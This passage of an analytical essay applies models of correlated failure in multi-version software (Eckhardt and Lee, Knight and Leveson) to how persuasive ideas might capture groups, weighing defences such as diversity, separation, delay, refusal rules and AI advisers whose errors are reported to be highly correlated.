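The persuasion experiments measured how far messages move people on average. That average can be low because every message is weak, or because nearly all messages do nothing and a few move everybody. In the 1980s, engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program.

### Programs that fail together

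In N-version programming, N teams separately write programs from the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and when their outputs differ, the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers expected separately written programs to fail independently, in which case two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this was too optimistic. Some inputs are hard for everybody. They let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. For a random input and two randomly chosen programs, the chance that both fail is

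E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. The variance is zero only if practically all inputs are equally hard, so only then do the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins under conditions that change at random. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25.

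The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures and the worst inputs cause a tenth of the programs to fail, so an average program fails on one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen programs.

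In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

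Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from independent failures, given their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the angle between them either 0 or 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several mistakes with others.

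Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. But their experiment shows that people with different training can work separately and still make mistakes in the same places.

### From programs to people

Eckhardt and Lee's model was about software. Applying it to persuasion is an analogy made here, not a result of theirs, and no experiment has tested it. Let x be a message from some source, such as a newspaper or an AI system, and let θ(x) be the message's susceptibility, the share of people it would move. If k people chosen at random each meet the same random message, the chance that it moves all of them is

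E[θᵏ] ≥ (E[θ])ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if k is 1 or every message moves the same share of people. The table compares two sources whose messages move 1 per cent of people on average.

| | Every message moves 1% of people | One message in 100 moves everyone, the rest nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random message moves one random person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that it moves two random people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
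| Chance that it moves ten random people | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that 1,000 random messages include a universal one | 0 | 99.996% |

An experimenter could not tell these sources apart by showing each message to only one person, but could do so quickly by showing the same message to two people.

Knight and Leveson could identify wrong answers by checking them against a reference program, but we cannot use the model's θ to distinguish an exploit from a good argument such as the pebble proof. The model also ignores communication between people, which matters a great deal for how ideas spread.

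### Searching for a universal message

If a share r of messages is universal, n random messages include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at one in 100 and n at 1,000, the chance is the 99.996 per cent shown in the table. With r at one in a billion, a searcher would need about 4.6 billion messages for a 99 per cent chance. However long it runs, a search can't find a better message than the best one its source contains. If that message moves 10 per cent of people, trying a million more won't produce one that moves 11 per cent.

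Failing to find a universal message is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the search was large. Suppose one message in a million is universal. A test of 1,000 random messages would probably find none, but a test of ten million would find at least one with probability above 99.99 per cent.

A searcher could easily recognise a universal message that worked at once. Testing it on five strangers would be enough to distinguish it from a message that moves 1 per cent of people, which has only one chance in 10 billion of moving all five. An idea that needs years of repetition would be much harder to identify, because each test would take years.

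Nobody has to search deliberately, either. People repeat the messages that moved them. If someone adopts an idea from a random message and passes it on unchanged, the chance that it moves the next random listener is

E[θ²] / E[θ]

Suppose every message from one source moves 1 per cent of people, while another source sends a few messages that move everyone and many that move no one. If a message has already moved one person, the chance that it will move another is 1 per cent for the first source and 100 per cent for the second, since only a universal message from the second source could have moved anyone. If people pass on the messages that moved them, gossip filters out weak ones. It also favours messages that people like to repeat, which may not be the ones they find most convincing.

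### Majorities

An idea doesn't have to move everyone to control a vote. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for a system that follows the majority of its programs also gives the chance that a message wins over most of a randomly chosen group:

| Size of group | If the message moves 40% of people | If it moves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 101 | about 2% | about 98% |

A large group that decides by majority vote is safer than a single person against a message that persuades fewer than half of people, but more exposed to one that persuades more than half. In an electorate of millions, the first kind of message will almost certainly fail and the second will almost certainly succeed. Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit for software systems in which several programs vote on the output. Adding programs doesn't prevent failure on inputs that defeat more than half of all programmers,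 and in one of their examples seven programs did better than any larger number.

Shared weaknesses conflict with a hopeful reading of Condorcet's jury theorem. This eighteenth-century result states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence assumption with weaker ones that allow for common influences on voters, and proved that large crowds are then fallible but still better than small groups. That is a reason to prefer large groups in general, but not when a persuader has chosen a message because it moves most people.

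### Thresholds and tipping points

People also influence one another, so an idea may need to move very few of them directly. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

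If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot stops at one person. In general, if F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Granovetter thought the model also covered rumours, since some people need to hear a rumour from several others before they believe and repeat it. An idea that directly persuaded only one person in a hundred could therefore spread to everyone, and experiments that test people one at a time would miss this.

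The missing threshold may be weaker protection than it looks. Granovetter assumed that people act exactly at their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them act a little early or late. If T is a person's threshold and L the level of participation, both in percentage points, that person takes part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a larger m means less randomness. With m at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds only about 3 per cent of the time on average, but someone whose threshold is one point above the current level still has a 45 per cent chance of joining. Participation can therefore cross small gaps, and a crowd with no instigator can start by accident. These effects grew stronger in larger groups. The model also lets people drop out by chance, so it does not make every riot succeed.

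In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, randomly paired people each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

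In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end, and converts eventually went back to the old one. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the other members switched. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, one more confederate was enough for the minority to succeed.

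This happened because people chose the name that had worked best for them in recent rounds. Suppose people remember twelve encounters and use the name they met most often. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, about 1.4 per cent of people will, by chance, have met it in most of those encounters, compared with 0.4 per cent if a fifth of the group uses it. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so more people switch. Once enough people use the new name, people switch to it faster than they switch back.

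Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure is not a law of society. Earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* attributes the difficulty of predicting tipping points to a lack of experimental data. Participants in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name over another, whereas people care about their religion or their politics. In Centola's model, a bias towards the established convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to change it, but the experiment did not test this.

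A convention also differs from a belief, because people can use a name or join a riot without being convinced of anything. An idea that spread this way might control collective decisions for years, then collapse when people discovered how few of them believed it. It would count as capture only if it also survived reflection, for instance because the committed minority persuaded the others in time or controlled what they could discuss.

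### A few decision-makers

An idea could take hold without persuading most of the population if a few people made the important decisions. Suppose a message persuades 20 per cent of people. It has a 20 per cent chance of persuading a ruler chosen at random, but only a 2 per cent chance of persuading at least five members of a committee of nine.

The committee offers much less protection against a persuader who can approach its members separately. Suppose there are ten such messages for the same idea, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of persuading each person. The chance that at least one persuades a single ruler is then 89 per cent, and the chance that a majority of the committee is persuaded, not necessarily by the same message, is 99.9 per cent. Real messages would be less independent than this, since someone who resists one argument for an idea will often resist the next. Leaders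 may also be harder to persuade than most people, or easier if flatterers surround them.

Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay on moral convergence thought even a global dictator would, in good conditions, probably discover what is valuable and pursue it. This hope depends on one mind, or a few, never encountering a persuasive mistake. The essay also lists early lock-in as a blocker to a very good future, meaning that the people in charge when the most important decisions are made may be unable to bring one about. If a persuasive mistake had captured those people, others who saw it later might be unable to reverse it.

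### Diversity of outlook

One defence is to keep people different. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. They showed that this makes simultaneous failures less likely, and that in theory such programs can even do better than independent ones. For two groups of people, A and B, the chance that a random message moves a random member of each is

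E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if messages that work well on one group tend to work badly on the other. Suppose that half of all messages move 20 per cent of A and nobody in B, while the other half do the reverse. Each group's average is 10 per cent, so if the two were independent, a random message would have a 1 in 100 chance of moving both a random person from A and a random person from B. The actual chance is zero, because no message moves anyone in both groups.

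Differences between people protect a population only if they affect how people respond to messages. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment differed in education and experience and still made the same mistakes. Socialists and conservatives disagree about a lot but may be equally prone to believe what they hear often. If that weakness comes from mental traits that nearly everyone inherits, variety of opinion will do little to remove it.

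Even useful diversity may not prevent capture if the susceptible group is large enough to outvote the rest. Society could require 80 per cent support for any irreversible decision, so that slightly more than a fifth of people could block an idea that had captured everyone else. But the same minority could also block a good decision, and if the harmful idea were already in force, the rule would help to keep it there. Diversity also slows ordinary decisions, because people who see the world very differently take longer to agree.

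### Separated groups

Separating groups of people can stop an idea from spreading. Suppose humanity lived in ten groups, each with an independent 10 per cent chance per century of producing an idea that would capture everyone who met it. If the groups were in contact, there would be a 65 per cent chance per century that such an idea would arise somewhere and capture everyone. If they were sealed off from one another, the chance that all ten would be captured in the same century would be one in 10 billion.

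There would still be a 65 per cent chance that the idea captured at least one group, which could spread it as soon as contact resumed. That group might also grow faster than the others or conquer them. The groups' chances of being captured may not be independent either. The survey chapter *Jury Theorems* describes independence as highly problematic even for voters who never communicate, and the two universities show how separated people can repeat each other's mistakes. Groups that thought about the same questions with the same mental faculties might each come up with the same bad idea.

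Small groups also take fewer people to win over. If a committed quarter of the members is enough to bring the rest along, an idea could spread through a group of 20 with five committed people, while a group of a billion would require 250 million. Separation also blocks good arguments as thoroughly as bad ones, so a group that had made a mistake would not hear from the outsiders best placed to point it out.

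### Delay

A society might wait, say, fifty years between accepting an idea and doing anything irreversible about it. Most measured persuasive effects shrank greatly within months, and a delay would also give critics time to respond. Waiting is a good defence against crazes, but it fails against an idea that grows more convincing the longer people think about it, or one whose followers remove its critics in the meantime.

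Waiting before acting on one particular idea is different from prolonging the whole period of reflection. A longer period gives people more time to correct mistakes, but also more time to come across a dangerous idea. If humanity had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of meeting an idea that captured it permanently, the chance of this happening would be 63 per cent over a thousand years and nearly 100 per cent over ten thousand. The randomness in Macy and Evtushenko's model adds to the concern, because a cascade that has failed to start many times may still start later. Whether a long reflection is safer than a short one therefore depends on whether people learn to resist such ideas faster than they encounter them.

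Delay also does direct harm if the idea is right, because waiting fifty years to end a harmful practice lets it hurt people for all that time.

### Refusing certain conclusions

People could decide in advance never to act on certain conclusions, however good the argument seemed. They might, for example, rule out killing a large part of the population or giving one person permanent power. Anyone who later found an argument for such an act convincing would treat the argument as suspect.

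Whether this is reasonable depends on how easily people can produce persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Suppose a conclusion has a 1 per cent chance of being true before anyone has argued for it, and that half of all true conclusions of this kind have a persuasive argument in their favour. If only one false conclusion in 1,000 has an equally persuasive argument, then hearing one changes the odds to

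(1/99) × (0.5/0.001) ≈ 5

so the conclusion is now about 83 per cent likely to be true. A policy of refusal would usually reject the truth. But if a skilled persuader could find an equally persuasive argument for half of all false conclusions, the odds would stay at 1 to 99. The argument would carry no information, and people would lose little by ignoring it.

A fixed policy can't adapt to whichever of these situations people are in, and it blocks true arguments along with false ones. A society that had resolved never to question slavery would have rejected the best moral arguments of its time. Forethought argues that if there is an objectively correct moral view, it would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. A policy of refusing whatever seems monstrous or absurd might then lead to a similar mistake, permanently ruling out the right answer.

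Refusal can also fail to stop a bad idea. Someone has to foresee and describe the dangerous conclusion, and a persuader may lead people to an equally harmful one that the description doesn't cover. People may also become convinced that the rule doesn't apply to the case in front of them. And a population already captured by a bad idea could use the same policy to protect it from criticism.

The policy has smaller drawbacks if it forbids only irreversible acts and leaves people free to discuss and believe what they like. A true argument could then keep gaining supporters until people agreed to change the rule. But any other idea that kept convincing people could get the rule changed in the same way, so the rule wouldn't stop it.

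### Advisers of a different design

Minds that do not share human weaknesses could warn people when they were falling for something. Such an adviser need not be very good to help. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a person who notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that notices 60 per cent. If they miss hazards independently, only 8 per cent of hazards (0.2 × 0.4) escape both, compared with 20 per cent for the person alone. But if the AI misses everything the person misses, the figure stays at 20 per cent.

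Existing AI models seem to be poor checks on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one set of tests, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a version of Knight and Leveson's experiment in which AI systems wrote the programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

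Consulting more AI models may add little if they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI forecasters. The three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the usual formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of equally good forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The paper's own figure is 1.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

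Using models from several companies doesn't solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. None of these studies tested whether AI models fall for the same persuasive messages as people. Models that learned from human writing might well do so, but tests of law or programming can't show how often.

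If an adviser has a truly different design, its refusal to be persuaded does not show that an argument is bad, because for every argument, even a valid one, some possible mind rejects it. People would need independent evidence of the adviser's judgement, such as a long record on questions whose answers they could check. They would also have to trust it just when they were most certain it was wrong. Forethought observes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, not whether their own values are mistaken. People who chose AI advisers in the same way would get little protection. Whoever controlled a widely trusted adviser could also use it to spread an idea to everyone at once.

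People might instead alter their own minds, so that humanity no longer had a single design. This could remove a weakness from part of the population, which could then warn the rest. But people would have to make a major and perhaps irreversible change before they had worked out what they valued, and Forethought expects those who changed themselves in different ways to diverge enormously in their moral views. If most people chose the same alteration, they would replace some of their current shared weaknesses with new ones that nobody had studied.
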